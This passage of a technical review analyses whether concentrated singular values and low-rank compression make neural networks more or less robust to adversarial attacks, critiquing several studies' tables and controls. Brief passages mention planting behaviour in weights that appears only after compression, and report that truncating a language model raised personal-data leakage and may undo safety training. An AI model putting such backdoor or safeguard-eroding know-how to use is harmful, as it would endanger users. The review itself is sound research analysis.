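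Limiting the rank changes the network in several ways at once:

- **Gain.** At a fixed Frobenius norm, a lower rank raises the smallest possible top gain. Going from rank 400 to rank 100 doubles it, although the actual top gain may be much higher at both ranks.
- **Capacity.** At rank 100, a 2,000-wide layer has only a tenth of its original number of weights, so the network may have to rely on cruder features.
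- **Weight decay.** Barsbey and colleagues use AdamW with a weight decay of 0.01 by default. Decay on two factors acts like a nuclear norm penalty on their product, as Kobayashi and colleagues showed, so factoring may also make the remaining singular values more unequal.

Barsbey and colleagues found the same fall in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where they also factored the convolutional layers. For this network they used ordinary weight decay instead of a fixed norm. This is a weaker control because weight decay itself lowers the rank of trained matrices, as Galanti and colleagues found. Weight decay also lets the scale differ between ranks, and Savostianova and colleagues found that the singular values of low-rank networks can grow very large. However, batch normalisation cancels much of the direct effect of scale in ResNet18.

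The pattern held in other settings:

- They repeated the experiments with a Wide ResNet on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and with VGG16 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The results were qualitatively the same.
- The main spectral experiments used ℓ2 attacks. On the fully connected networks and ResNet18, ℓ∞ attacks gave the same trend.
- On ResNet18, so did FGSM, two stronger gradient-based attacks and Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradients. The last result makes it unlikely that the trend came from gradients that were merely easier to follow in the concentrated networks.

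Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, did not remove the effect either. With PGD examples making up half of each batch, it improved robustness overall, but the lower-rank networks still did worse than the higher-rank ones. Fine-tuning an ordinary network on attacked images gave the same pattern.

### How closely the bound follows the damage

Barsbey and colleagues also tested their theoretical bound on how much an attack can increase the loss. The bound applies to two-class problems, so they split MNIST into the digits 0–4 and 5–9. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 300 units, varied the rank of those layers, and compared the bound with the measured increase in loss. The two had a correlation of 0.947, but the bound was about ten times the measured increase.

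A bound that is consistently ten times too high can still rank networks by fragility, but it is a poor guarantee.

The correlation is also weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. All the networks belong to one family, in which Barsbey and colleagues deliberately varied the rank. If the loss gap rises as the rank falls, any other quantity that rises as the rank falls will correlate with the gap, even if it has nothing to do with the cause. The bound combines compressibility, spread, Frobenius norm and interlayer alignment, and the correlation does not show which of them matters. Comparing networks with the same rank but different spreads or norms would be a harder test.

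They also measured sensitivity around individual images. For 1,000 test images, they divided the change in the hidden features under attack by the length of the perturbation. The largest and the average of these ratios rose and fell together across the networks, and both followed the global bound. A global bound can be large because of inputs that never occur, but here sensitivity also increased around real digits.

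### The transformer results concern rows

Barsbey and colleagues present their spectral results as plots. They do tabulate robust accuracies for networks of varying compressibility, but in those experiments they varied row sparsity, in which a few rows hold most of the weight. The table covers two pretrained image transformers, a vision transformer (ViT) fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and a Swin Transformer fine-tuned on SVHN, each with row-sparsity penalties of different strengths.

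| Penalty strength | ViT robust accuracy | ViT clean accuracy | Swin robust accuracy | Swin clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.3% | 92.0% | 38.4% | 88.9% |
| 0.01 | 21.9% | 89.3% | 32.6% | 88.0% |
| 0.1 | 11.1% | 82.9% | 8.3% | 87.5% |

Swin's robust accuracy fell by 30 percentage points, while its clean accuracy barely changed. The extra loss caused by the attack rose only moderately, from 0.51 to 0.79, but such an increase can evidently change many predictions when the margins are small.

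These results are only indirect evidence about singular values. A matrix with k non-zero rows has rank at most k, so extreme row sparsity also concentrates the singular values. But a low-rank matrix need not be row-sparse, and the experiments do not show whether the damage came from dominant rows or from dominant singular directions. The main results for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, have the same limitation, as does the transfer experiment, in which row sparsity learned on CIFAR-100 also reduced robustness on CIFAR-10.

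### The earlier study with the opposite result

Langenberg and colleagues measured concentration by dividing the nuclear norm by the Frobenius norm. They call this ratio the effective rank, a term that already has several other meanings. The ratio equals √k when the k nonzero singular values are equal, and it does not depend on the scale of the matrix. A nuclear norm penalty reduces this ratio when the Frobenius norm is fixed, so both groups were training networks to lower it.

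They began with adversarial training. Their digit classifier had five hidden layers of 20 units each and used tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, instead of ReLU. They trained it normally, then fine-tuned it on FGSM or PGD examples. The effective rank fell in some layers, most visibly in the first, whose weights had looked like noise and now showed strongly correlated patterns. In a small convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing, the effective rank of the second layer fell slightly, more with PGD than with FGSM.

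They then tested whether concentrated weights would make a network robust without adversarial training. In the digit classifier, they penalised the nuclear norm of the first layer, mostly together with an ℓ1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes individual weights towards zero. Attacks succeeded less often on networks trained this way.

The clothing network gives a cleaner test, because Langenberg and colleagues kept the ℓ1 penalty on the first two layers constant while they increased the nuclear norm penalty on the second. Robustness improved significantly as the penalty rose. Clean accuracy fell:

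| Training of the clothing network | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.4% |
| ℓ1 penalty only | 89.2% |
| ℓ1 and nuclear norm penalty of 0.05 | 86.2% |
| ℓ1 and nuclear norm penalty of 0.1 | 86.1% |
| ℓ1 and nuclear norm penalty of 0.5 | 84.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 86.4% |

They measured robustness by the fooling ratio, the share of correctly classified images that an attack changes. This is effectively 1 minus the ratio of robust to clean accuracy that Barsbey and colleagues use. The lower clean accuracy can hardly explain the improvement, because the attacks fooled the ordinary network on nearly all the images it had classified correctly. Removing a few hard images would leave its fooling ratio close to 100%.

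The attack fooled the ordinary network almost every time, so the experiment could detect a gain in robustness but hardly any loss. Langenberg and colleagues also used only gradient-based attacks, which could have overestimated robustness if the penalties made the gradients less useful to an attacker. None of the penalties matched adversarial training, and the researchers concluded that low rank and sparsity do not fully explain its success.

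### Does scale explain the disagreement?

A nuclear norm penalty can lower or raise the largest singular value, depending on whether the Frobenius norm is fixed. Suppose a matrix has singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the penalty subtracts 1 from each.

| | Before the penalty | After, with free scale | After, rescaled to the old Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4.4, 2.9, 1.5, 0 |
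| Frobenius norm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Nuclear norm / Frobenius norm | 1.83 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Stable rank | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Top gain | 4 | 3 | 4.4 |

The spectrum becomes equally concentrated in both cases, but the top gain falls by 25% when the scale is free and rises by 10% when it is fixed. Langenberg and colleagues left the scale free and Barsbey and colleagues fixed it, so the signs of their results match this simple calculation.

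Barsbey and colleagues saw a similar conflict in their row-sparsity experiments. They mostly used a penalty that does not depend on the scale of the weights, but they also trained ResNet18 with group lasso, the standard penalty, which shrinks the weights as it makes the rows sparse. A very weak group lasso penalty improved robustness, and stronger ones reduced it. They attribute this to smaller weights helping and greater compressibility hurting, with the harm outweighing the benefit at stronger penalties.

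Scale is therefore a plausible explanation, but it has not been tested for the nuclear norm. In the clothing network, robustness kept improving as the penalty increased tenfold, without the reversal seen with group lasso. The penalties covered only the first one or two layers, so the later layers could have grown to compensate. Langenberg and colleagues did not report the network's overall gain or its margins. Retraining their networks with the norms fixed would show whether the sign of the effect reverses.

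Other differences between the studies could matter too.

**Sparsity of individual weights.** Barsbey and colleagues added an ℓ1 penalty to their networks. It could offset the harm from row sparsity under ℓ∞ attacks, but not the harm from concentrated singular values under ℓ2 attacks. Langenberg and colleagues combined ℓ1 and nuclear norm penalties and tested them with ℓ∞ attacks, against which sparsity is more likely to help. But they kept the ℓ1 penalty constant in the clothing network, so it alone cannot explain why robustness improved as the nuclear norm penalty rose.

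Attack size may explain the different results. The ℓ∞ attack on the digits could change each pixel by 0.05, which allows a Euclidean length of up to 1.4. Barsbey and colleagues' default ℓ2 budget for ordinarily trained networks is 0.125, about a tenth as large. A network can resist small perturbations well and larger ones badly, or the reverse. The type of attack (ℓ∞ or ℓ2) is a less likely explanation, because low-rank networks also did worse against ℓ∞ attacks in the later study.

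Concentrating a layer's weights in one singular direction can raise its largest singular value by a smaller factor when the layer is narrow. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a random 20 × 784 matrix has a stable rank of about 15, so concentrating it completely at a fixed Frobenius norm would raise its largest singular value less than fourfold. The 400 × 784 matrix that Barsbey and colleagues trained starts with a stable rank of about 136, so the same change could raise its largest singular value nearly twelvefold.

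Langenberg and colleagues prove that low rank can make a linear classifier more robust to attacks by removing directions that the data do not use. Suppose all inputs are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) and the classifier adds the two coordinates. An attack that changes each coordinate by up to ε can move the score by 2ε, so it succeeds once ε exceeds 0.5. Projecting the weights onto the first coordinate leaves the clean scores unchanged, but the attack now needs ε above 1.

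The benefit in this example does not depend on scale, because multiplying the remaining weight by any positive constant changes neither decision and leaves the limit at 1. Low rank could therefore make a network more robust even at a fixed Frobenius norm, if it removes directions that only an attacker would use. Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. But both groups tested networks on handwritten digits, so the choice of data alone does not explain why the benefit outweighed the harm in only one study.

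### A retest on ResNet-18

In *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both of Langenberg and colleagues' claims on larger networks and found support for neither. They used the same measure of effective rank but computed it from the full matrix that a convolution applies to an image, whereas Langenberg and colleagues used the matrix of filters.

Goldblum and colleagues took trained networks and trained them for 15 more epochs (passes through the data). Meanwhile, they either lowered the effective rank by repeatedly setting small singular values to zero or raised it by capping the large ones. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using 20-step PGD.

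| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.7% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, rank lowered | 94.4% | 31.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary, rank raised | 93.7% | 22.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 74.3% | 35.4% |
| Adversarial, rank lowered | 78.3% | 73.2% | 33.7% |
| Adversarial, rank raised | 80.0% | 74.9% | 35.6% |

Lowering the rank did not make either network more robust. After adversarial training, it reduced accuracy by 1.7 percentage points at the larger budget, and by 2.0 points in a version of the network without skip connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer. These losses are in the same direction as the later results of Barsbey and colleagues, but they are small. The raised-rank network outperformed ordinary adversarial training by 0.2 points, which is less than the sampling error on 10,000 test images.

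Lowering the rank may have had little effect because of how it was done. Setting the smallest singular values to zero leaves the largest one, and therefore the maximum gain, unchanged, and it hardly alters the stable rank. The experiment shows that low rank alone gives little protection, but it barely tests whether a dominant singular direction is harmful.

The results for ordinarily trained networks are harder to reconcile with the idea that dominant directions cause fragility. Capping the largest singular values should have reduced the worst-case gain, but robust accuracy at 1/255 fell from 32% to 22%, and from 31% to 19% without skip connections. The largest singular values may have carried much of the signal. In that case, capping them would weaken the image's own features along with the perturbation, and batch normalisation could scale the remaining features back up. Goldblum and colleagues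 did not test this explanation.

Their conclusion about adversarial training was that robustness does not require low-rank layers. Even if adversarial training lowers the rank in some networks, this would not show that low rank made them robust. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) argues that the training in effect penalises a network's gain around its training examples. The gain also depends on the alignment between layers, which units are active and the overall scale, so it can fall around real images while the weights become more concentrated. This would reconcile the finding of Langenberg and colleagues with that of Barsbey and colleagues, who compared adversarially trained networks of different ranks.

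### High effective rank and noisy training data

More recent evidence also links spread-out weights to a different kind of robustness. Zhang and colleagues started with their two small transformers, which had very different effective ranks but both had perfect test accuracy. They trained both further on the original arithmetic problems plus 500 new examples, then tested how well each network still solved original problems it had not seen in training.

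| New training examples | Low effective rank (AdamW) | High effective rank (sampled) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | About 75% | About 95% |
| x² + y, modulo 37 | About 84% | Above 98% |
| x + y, modulo 37 | About 97% | About 100% |

The high-rank network retained the original task better than the AdamW network in every case, and the difference was greatest when the new examples had no pattern. Its weights changed direction more in most layers, including all the attention and feed-forward layers except the down-projection, so staying closer to its starting weights does not explain the better retention. Its effective rank in those layers fell during the extra training but remained much higher than the AdamW network's. In the query matrix, it fell from 96.8 to 68, while the AdamW network's stayed near 2.

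Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the higher effective rank. However, they compared only one starting network of each kind and repeated only the extra training with ten random seeds. They also did not change the rank independently of the training method. The sampled network came from a much larger region of possible solutions, which could itself explain why it tolerated changes to its weights. The noise was in the training data, so the experiment does not show how either network would respond to a perturbed input. The results support a link between concentrated weights and forgetting, which may or may not extend to adversarial attacks.

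### What each experiment held fixed

| Experiment | Scale | Clean accuracy | Margin | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barsbey and colleagues, nuclear norm penalty on digits | First layer's norm fixed | Not held fixed | No control | Same number of weights |
| Barsbey and colleagues, low-rank fully connected networks | Norms fixed | Ratio of robust to clean accuracy | No control | Falls with rank |
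| Barsbey and colleagues, low-rank ResNet18 | Weight decay | Ratio of robust to clean accuracy | No control | Falls with rank |
| Langenberg and colleagues | No control | Only correctly classified images count | No control | Same number of weights |
| Goldblum and colleagues | No control | Within about 1.3 points | No control | Same layer sizes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Total norm fixed | 100% in both networks | No control; training loss differs | Same network design |

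The experiments by Barsbey and colleagues are the best evidence that training for concentration reduces adversarial robustness. They cover several networks and attacks, and the fixed-norm runs rule out the simplest explanation based on scale, that the penalty only shrinks the weights. The digit experiment also keeps the number of weights the same, so the smaller size of the factored networks can't be the only reason for the trend. A strong penalty may still restrict what a network can learn as much as removing weights would.

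None of the experiments in the table controls for the margin. A more concentrated network with the same gain but half the typical margin would fail under perturbations about half as large. Concentrated weights could reduce robust accuracy in this way if they leave the network with fewer features for telling classes apart. Barsbey and colleagues measured higher feature sensitivity, which suggests that gain plays a part, but without the margins it is unclear how much of the lost robustness is due to gain.

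## Experiments that flatten or cut the singular values

If concentrated singular values make a network fragile, making them more equal should make it more robust. Several groups have trained networks this way. Others have removed the small singular values from already trained networks, which makes a layer more compressible but leaves its largest gain unchanged.

### Shrinking the largest singular value

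The earliest of these methods, introduced by Yoshida and Miyato (2017) in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, adds a multiple of each layer's squared spectral norm to the training loss. The gradient of this penalty is proportional to σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, so it shrinks the largest singular value and doesn't change the others. For example, if the singular values are 4, 3, 2 and 1 and one step reduces the largest by 10%, the stable rank rises from 1.9 to 2.1, whereas weight decay would leave it at 1.9 because it shrinks all the singular values by the same factor.

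A full singular value decomposition at every step would be too slow, so Yoshida and Miyato used power iteration. This method multiplies a vector by W and then by Wᵀ, which strengthens its component along v₁ relative to the rest. One round per training step was enough because each step could start from the previous step's vector.

The penalty was meant to improve accuracy on new data, on the hypothesis that high sensitivity to perturbations reduces it. A DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-100 in batches of 4,096 reached 69.7% test accuracy with the penalty, 67.1% with weight decay and 63.9% with neither. With batches of 64, weight decay did slightly better. These accuracies are for unaltered images, so they don't show whether the penalty also protects against attacks.

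### Holding the singular values in a narrow band

Savostianova and colleagues keep all the singular values of a low-rank layer within a narrow range. They write the layer as USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular unit columns and the small matrix S has the same singular values as the layer. After each update, they calculate the root mean square s of those values and clip them to the range [s − ε, s + ε]. Setting ε = τs/(2 + τ) keeps the condition number at or below 1 + τ.

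With τ = 0.1, for example, the singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, whose root mean square is 5.07, become 5.32, 4.83, 4.83 and 4.83. The band therefore lowers both the condition number and the top gain. At τ = 0.1, the top gain is within 10% of the lowest possible for a matrix of that rank and Frobenius norm.

They compared this method with ordinary training, with plain low-rank training (W = UVᵀ), and with Cayley SGD and projected SGD, two full-rank methods that keep every singular value at 1. They tested LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST digits and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 photographs. They attacked the networks with FGSM, changing pixels by up to 0.06 on MNIST and 0.006 (about 1.5/255) on CIFAR-10.

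| Training method | Weights removed | Condition number limit | LeNet5 under attack | VGG16 clean | VGG16 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | None | 93.3% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Cayley SGD | 0% | 1 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 45.1% |
| Projected SGD | 0% | 1 | 62.6% | 85.8% | 41.2% |
| Plain low-rank | 50% | None | 90.9% | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| Band | 50% | 1 | 95.8% | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| Band | 50% | 1.1 | 96.7% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
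| Band | 50% | 1.5 | 96.1% | 90.0% | 48.8% |
| Plain low-rank | 80% | None | 86.9% | 88.1% | 32.3% |
| Band | 80% | 1 | 95.1% | 90.5% | 42.4% |
| Band | 80% | 1.1 | 94.8% | 90.6% | 37.6% |

Low-rank networks trained with the band always did better under attack than plain low-rank networks of the same size, by 3 to 14 percentage points on VGG16. This is good evidence that the band helps low-rank networks against this attack.

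But the condition number does not predict which network is most robust. The full-rank VGG16 networks with a condition number of 1 did worse than the ordinary network. On the digits, Cayley SGD and projected SGD both kept all singular values equal, yet their accuracies under attack were 95% and 63%, while their clean accuracies differed by only two points. VGG16 did best at a condition-number limit of 1.1 with half the weights removed, but did better at 1 with 80% removed. If the condition number were the main cause of fragility, networks with the same limit should not differ like this in robustness.

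FGSM is also a weak attack, because its single step misses errors that a series of smaller steps would find. If a method makes the gradient at the clean image less predictive of the loss further away, it can raise accuracy under FGSM without making errors rarer.

### Penalising unequal singular values

Schotthöfer and colleagues replaced the fixed band with a penalty, β times the quantity R(S) from their condition-number bound, which measures how far the squared singular values are from equality. If α² is the mean squared singular value, gradient descent on the penalty changes each singular value σ at a rate of

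−2βσ(σ² − α²) / R(S)

The penalty lowers values above α and raises values below it, but large values move faster. With singular values of 10 and 1, the 10 falls ten times as fast as the 1 rises. Acting alone, the penalty therefore also shrinks the matrix, lowering its squared Frobenius norm at a rate of 4βR(S). A gain in robustness could come from more equal singular values or from smaller weights.

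Each training iteration has three stages:

1. Add the gradient directions to U and V, which doubles the rank.
2. Train the small matrix S for several steps on the loss plus the penalty.
3. Drop the smallest singular values, up to a set fraction of the Frobenius norm.

The rank of each layer can therefore grow or shrink during training, whereas Savostianova and colleagues had to choose it in advance.

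The main example is VGG16 on UCM, a set of 2,100 aerial photographs in 21 classes of land use. In the seventh layer, the ordinary network had 128 singular values between 0.94 and 1.86, giving a condition number of 1.97. The low-rank network, trained without the penalty, had 64 between 0.82 and 2.78, giving a condition number of 3.38. Under an attack of size 0.3, the ordinary network classified 54.96% of the images correctly and the low-rank one 43.39%.

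Schotthöfer and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the higher condition number. However, the largest singular value was also 49% higher, and the greater amplification would explain the result as well. A comparison of one layer is weak evidence for either explanation, and they note that the difference may be smaller in other layers. Without the penalty, the fourth layer's condition number rose above 1,000 within a few iterations, so conditioning varied greatly between layers.

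The attack, called ℓ2-FGSM, divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies it by ε. Despite the name, ε is therefore the largest change to any one pixel value, not the Euclidean length of the whole change, and most values change by less. Like ordinary FGSM, the attack takes only one step.

They also applied the penalty to full-rank networks, so its effect can be separated from that of low rank. In the table, both penalised networks use the penalty strength that worked best against this attack. All four networks had clean accuracies between 92% and 95%.

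| VGG16 on aerial photographs | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full rank, no penalty | 76.4% | 55.0% |
| Full rank, penalty | 86.3% | 68.0% |
| Low rank, no penalty | 72.4% | 43.4% |
| Low rank, penalty | 78.7% | 53.3% |

The low-rank networks have about 95% fewer weights than the full-rank ones. With the penalty, a low-rank network roughly matches a full-rank network without it, which is useful in practice. But the penalty helps the full-rank network at least as much. At ε = 0.3, the low-rank network scores 12 points below the full-rank one when neither has the penalty and 15 points below when both do. The penalty therefore offsets the loss of robustness without removing its cause, which may partly be the network's reduced capacity.

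The effect does not increase steadily with β. In the full-rank network, a penalty of β = 0.01 reduced accuracy at ε = 0.3 from 55.0% to 48.9%, while β = 0.1 raised it to 68.0%.

A comparison with LoRA, another low-rank method, casts more doubt on the proposed mechanism. LoRA does not keep the columns of U and V perpendicular, so equalising the singular values of S does not equalise those of the layer. With the penalty on S, the LoRA network was 73.8% accurate at ε = 0.1, compared with 78.7% for Schotthöfer and colleagues' network. They take this as evidence that perpendicular columns help. But the LoRA network also had lower clean accuracy (88.6% against 94.6%), and both networks kept 83% of their clean accuracy under attack. Their own network without the penalty kept 77%. The penalty may work partly by shrinking the weights, or in some other way that doesn't require equal singular values.

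They also used two attacks of five steps each, Jitter and Mixup. At the largest sizes tested on the aerial photographs, the VGG16 networks had these accuracies:

| Attack | Full rank | Low rank | Low rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jitter, ε = 0.045 | 85.1% | 67.4% | 79.8% |
| Mixup, ε = 0.75 | 23.1% | 20.1% | 47.3% |

The benefit therefore extends beyond one-step attacks. But Schotthöfer and colleagues chose the best β separately for each network and attack, which makes the results look better than a single setting would. Mixup also uses scaled-down copies of the image, and they suggest that this may explain the large gain against it, but they did not test this explanation. A vision transformer recovered less accuracy. On the same photographs, its accuracy under one-step attacks of size 0.3 was 89.7% at full rank, 62.5% at low rank and 69.9% at low rank with the penalty.

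### Muon in adversarial training

The Muon optimiser also tends to make singular values more equal in ordinary training. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps networks learn from attacked images.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 against AutoPGD, randomly choosing for each batch either ℓ∞ attacks or ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all pixel changes. They measured union robust accuracy, the share of images a network classifies correctly under all three attack types (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1). They also tracked the median and maximum spectral norms of the layers.

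| Network | SGD | Muon | AdamW | AdamW's spectral norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 40.37% | 39.27% | 36.53% | Smallest of the three |
| Wide ResNet (WRN-34-10) | 37.74% | 37.89% | 37.15% | Largest of the three |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | 29.62% | 27.03% | 12.02% | Largest of the three |

Spectral norms had no consistent relationship with robustness. On PreActResNet-18, AdamW produced the smallest norms and the lowest robust accuracy. On the Wide ResNet, it produced the largest norms, but its robust accuracy was within a percentage point of that of the other optimizers. On the vision transformer, AdamW had the largest norms and the worst result, but its training had largely failed, with only 27% accuracy on clean images.

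This is less surprising for the two convolutional networks, because with batch normalisation a large spectral norm need not mean a large gain.

Muon's limit on the spectral norm did not matter in these experiments either. With a weight decay of 0.0005, the limit is about 2,000, but the largest norm in any network was about 55. Yan and colleagues interpret the limit as protection against runaway growth and note that Muon does not necessarily produce smaller norms than SGD.

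The condition number fits the PreActResNet-18 results better. Its average across layers stayed near 5 with Muon and SGD but rose to about 50 with AdamW within 30 epochs. Yan and colleagues suggest that the balance of the singular values may matter more than their size.

But AdamW also produced a less accurate classifier, with a clean accuracy of 66.3%, compared with 79.2% for SGD and 77.5% for Muon. Union robust accuracy was 55% of clean accuracy for AdamW and 51% for the other two, so the AdamW network lost a smaller share of its correct answers under attack. Its low robust accuracy may therefore reflect poor training in general. Three optimisers and one network are too few to tell whether the condition number has an effect of its own.

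Muon has no consistent advantage over SGD. It did better on a larger Wide ResNet (39.15% against 36.51%) but worse on the much larger ImageNet dataset (16.2% against 20.2%). Yan and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights where small changes barely affect the loss. It reached 40.64% on WRN-34-10, better than Muon, without equalising the singular values of its updates.

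### What truncation does to gain

Truncation sets the smallest singular values of a trained matrix to zero, which leaves the layer's maximum gain unchanged but can still affect robustness. If the removed directions helped the correct class, the margin shrinks and a smaller perturbation can change the answer. The network becomes more robust if those directions were mainly useful to an attacker. Goldblum and colleagues found little change in robustness when they lowered the rank of ResNet-18 this way, with further training.

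Relative gain can only get worse within a single layer. For an input x, its largest possible value is

σ₁‖x‖ / ‖Wx‖

Truncation leaves σ₁ and x unchanged. It cannot increase ‖Wx‖, because it only removes components of the output. The ratio therefore rises or stays the same for every input that the truncated matrix does not map to zero.

The earlier matrix with singular values 10 and 1 doubles the length of an input at 80° to v₁, and the largest relative gain at this input is 5.0. Removing the smaller singular value reduces the gain of the input to 1.74 and raises the largest relative gain to 5.8, even though the condition number falls from 10 to 1.

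In a deep network, truncation can also stop one layer's output from passing through the next. In the earlier crossed pair of layers, each layer stretches only the direction that the other does not stretch, so removing the smaller singular value from both makes the output zero for every input. The network is then useless, even though no perturbation can change its output. Tests of truncated models have to distinguish this kind of stability from robustness.

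Truncation also creates a separate security risk, because an attacker can plant behaviour in a model's weights that appears only after someone compresses it.

### Truncated language models

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, tested low-rank compression on two language models, LLaMA-2 13B and Qwen-2.5 7B. In each matrix, they kept only the largest singular values that together made up a given share of the sum, usually 70%, 50% or 30%. The rank therefore varied between matrices, and they did not report it. In a random square matrix, the largest 28% of the singular values make up half the sum. At the 50% setting, a random matrix with LLaMA-2 13B's width of 5,120 would keep about 1,400 singular values, and a matrix with more of the sum in its largest singular values would keep fewer.

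The robustness tests covered three tasks: judging the sentiment of a sentence (SST-2), deciding whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), and deciding how one sentence relates logically to another (MNLI). The adversarial versions of these tasks came from AdvGLUE++, a collection of texts altered to cause errors while largely keeping their meaning. For plain truncation, the table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was on the altered texts than on the originals.

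| Model | Share of singular values' total kept | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 100% | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 70% | 17.3 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 50% | 19.6 | 9.9 | −3.2 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 30% | −3.5 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100% | 21.9 | 63.4 | 23.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 70% | 2.3 | 1.2 | 16.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 50% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

Most of the drops are smaller after truncation, and Asante and colleagues conclude that compression tends to make the models more robust. Two other compression methods gave mixed results on LLaMA-2. One of them, FWSVD, weights the parameters by importance before factoring the matrix. At the 50% setting, its drops were 30.2 points on SST-2 and 22.9 on MNLI, both larger than without compression.

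A small drop indicates robustness only if the model still performs the task. A model that guesses, or always gives the same answer, has a drop near zero because an attack cannot make it much worse. Asante and colleagues do not report clean accuracy on these tasks, so their results do not rule this out. Two of LLaMA-2's drops are negative, meaning it did better on the altered texts, and Qwen's are close to zero on two tasks. The uncompressed LLaMA-2 7B had a drop of only 0.14 points on SST-2, so a near-zero drop can occur without truncation.

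Another of their tests suggests that truncation did serious damage. When LLaMA-2 13B classified actions as wrong or not wrong without worked examples, its accuracy fell from 53% before compression to 13% at the 50% setting and 5% at the 30% setting. With worked examples, the corresponding figures were 63%, 57% and 53%. The last is close to the 50% that guessing would give if the two classes were balanced.

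The altered texts were also the same for every model, so the attack never adapted to the truncated weights. A compressed model can look robust simply because the attack was designed for another model, as the VGG16 experiments of Schotthöfer and colleagues show. On images attacked using the ordinary network at ε = 1, that network was 33% accurate and the low-rank network, trained without the penalty, was 76% accurate. When the attack targeted each network directly at ε = 0.3, the low-rank network did worse, with 43% accuracy against 55%.

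Asante and colleagues explain their results with the condition-number theorem. Truncation removes the smallest singular values, so the smallest remaining one is larger and the condition number falls. But truncation also makes the layer erase some input directions, and the theorem's bound does not hold for such a layer. The single-layer calculation above shows that truncation cannot lower the largest relative gain at any input, even though it lowers the condition number.

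The measurements do not follow the condition number either. With plain truncation, keeping a smaller share of the singular values never raises the condition number. If the condition number alone explained LLaMA-2's drop, the drop would shrink steadily on both SST-2 and MNLI. On SST-2, it instead rose slightly between the 70% and 50% settings, then vanished at 30%. On MNLI, it was smallest at 50% and twice the uncompressed figure at 30%.

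Truncation can also remove behaviour that depends on weak directions. When asked directly for personal details mentioned earlier in a conversation, LLaMA-2 13B revealed them 6% of the time before compression and 57% of the time at the 50% setting. Asante and colleagues argue that the model's internal refusal signal lies partly along the output directions that truncation deletes. Staats and colleagues similarly suggest that compression could undo some safety training. But the LLaMA-2 model tested was the base version, which lacks the chat version's safety training, and it rarely refused even before compression. A general loss of ability may therefore explain more of the change than the loss of a refusal signal.

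### Pruning, spread and interlayer alignment

Barsbey and colleagues tested cuts that take into account how the weights are distributed. They removed whole filters from ResNet18 networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, so these experiments concern the sizes of filters rather than singular values.

They first compared an ordinary network with one whose training had concentrated its weights in fewer filters. Before pruning, the ordinary network had higher clean and robust accuracy. As they removed more filters, it lost accuracy much faster, until the concentrated network was considerably more accurate. But no pruned version of the concentrated network matched the unpruned ordinary one.

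Barsbey and colleagues then changed how they chose the filters, setting the same compression error ε for every layer and removing as many filters as that error allowed. Pruning often removes the same fraction of filters from every layer, which can severely damage a layer whose filters are all about equally important.

Suppose one layer has filters of size 10, 1, 1 and 1, and another has four filters of size 4. Removing half the filters from each layer, smallest first, discards 15% of the first layer's total filter size and 50% of the second's. A limit of 25% per layer instead allows removing three filters from the first layer and one from the second. Both methods remove four filters, but the limit reduces the largest loss in any layer from 50% to 25%.

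Another change was to penalise differences in size among the largest 5% of filters in each layer during training. This reduces the gap between the largest filters, called the spread, without making the layer less compressible. With both changes, the networks kept more of their clean and robust accuracy after pruning. This supports the prediction that spread matters as well as compressibility, although the combined improvement does not show how much each change contributed.

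The result does not carry over directly to singular values, because filters of equal size can still have a dominant singular direction. For example, if all the filters in a layer are identical, the matrix has rank one and all its gain lies along a single direction.

Penalizing interlayer alignment also made the compressible networks more robust. This penalty can lower the gain of the whole network more directly, because it can work without changing any singular value. A network may therefore be able to keep concentrated weights and still become harder to attack.

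## Do attacks follow the dominant singular directions?

Barsbey and colleagues found that when they concentrated the weights of a digit classifier, attacks aligned more with the dominant singular directions. But an attack that follows the gradient aligns with these directions to some extent in any network, fragile or not, so a measured alignment means little without an estimate of how much alignment to expect.

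### How much alignment the algebra predicts

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's output, before ReLU. The gradient with respect to the layer's input is then Wᵀg, which the singular value decomposition splits into

input gradient = σ₁(u₁·g)v₁ + σ₂(u₂·g)v₂ + σ₃(u₃·g)v₃ + …

If g has no preferred direction, the products u₁·g, u₂·g and so on have the same mean square. The share of the gradient's squared length that lies along v₁ is then, on average, about

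σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) = 1 / stable rank

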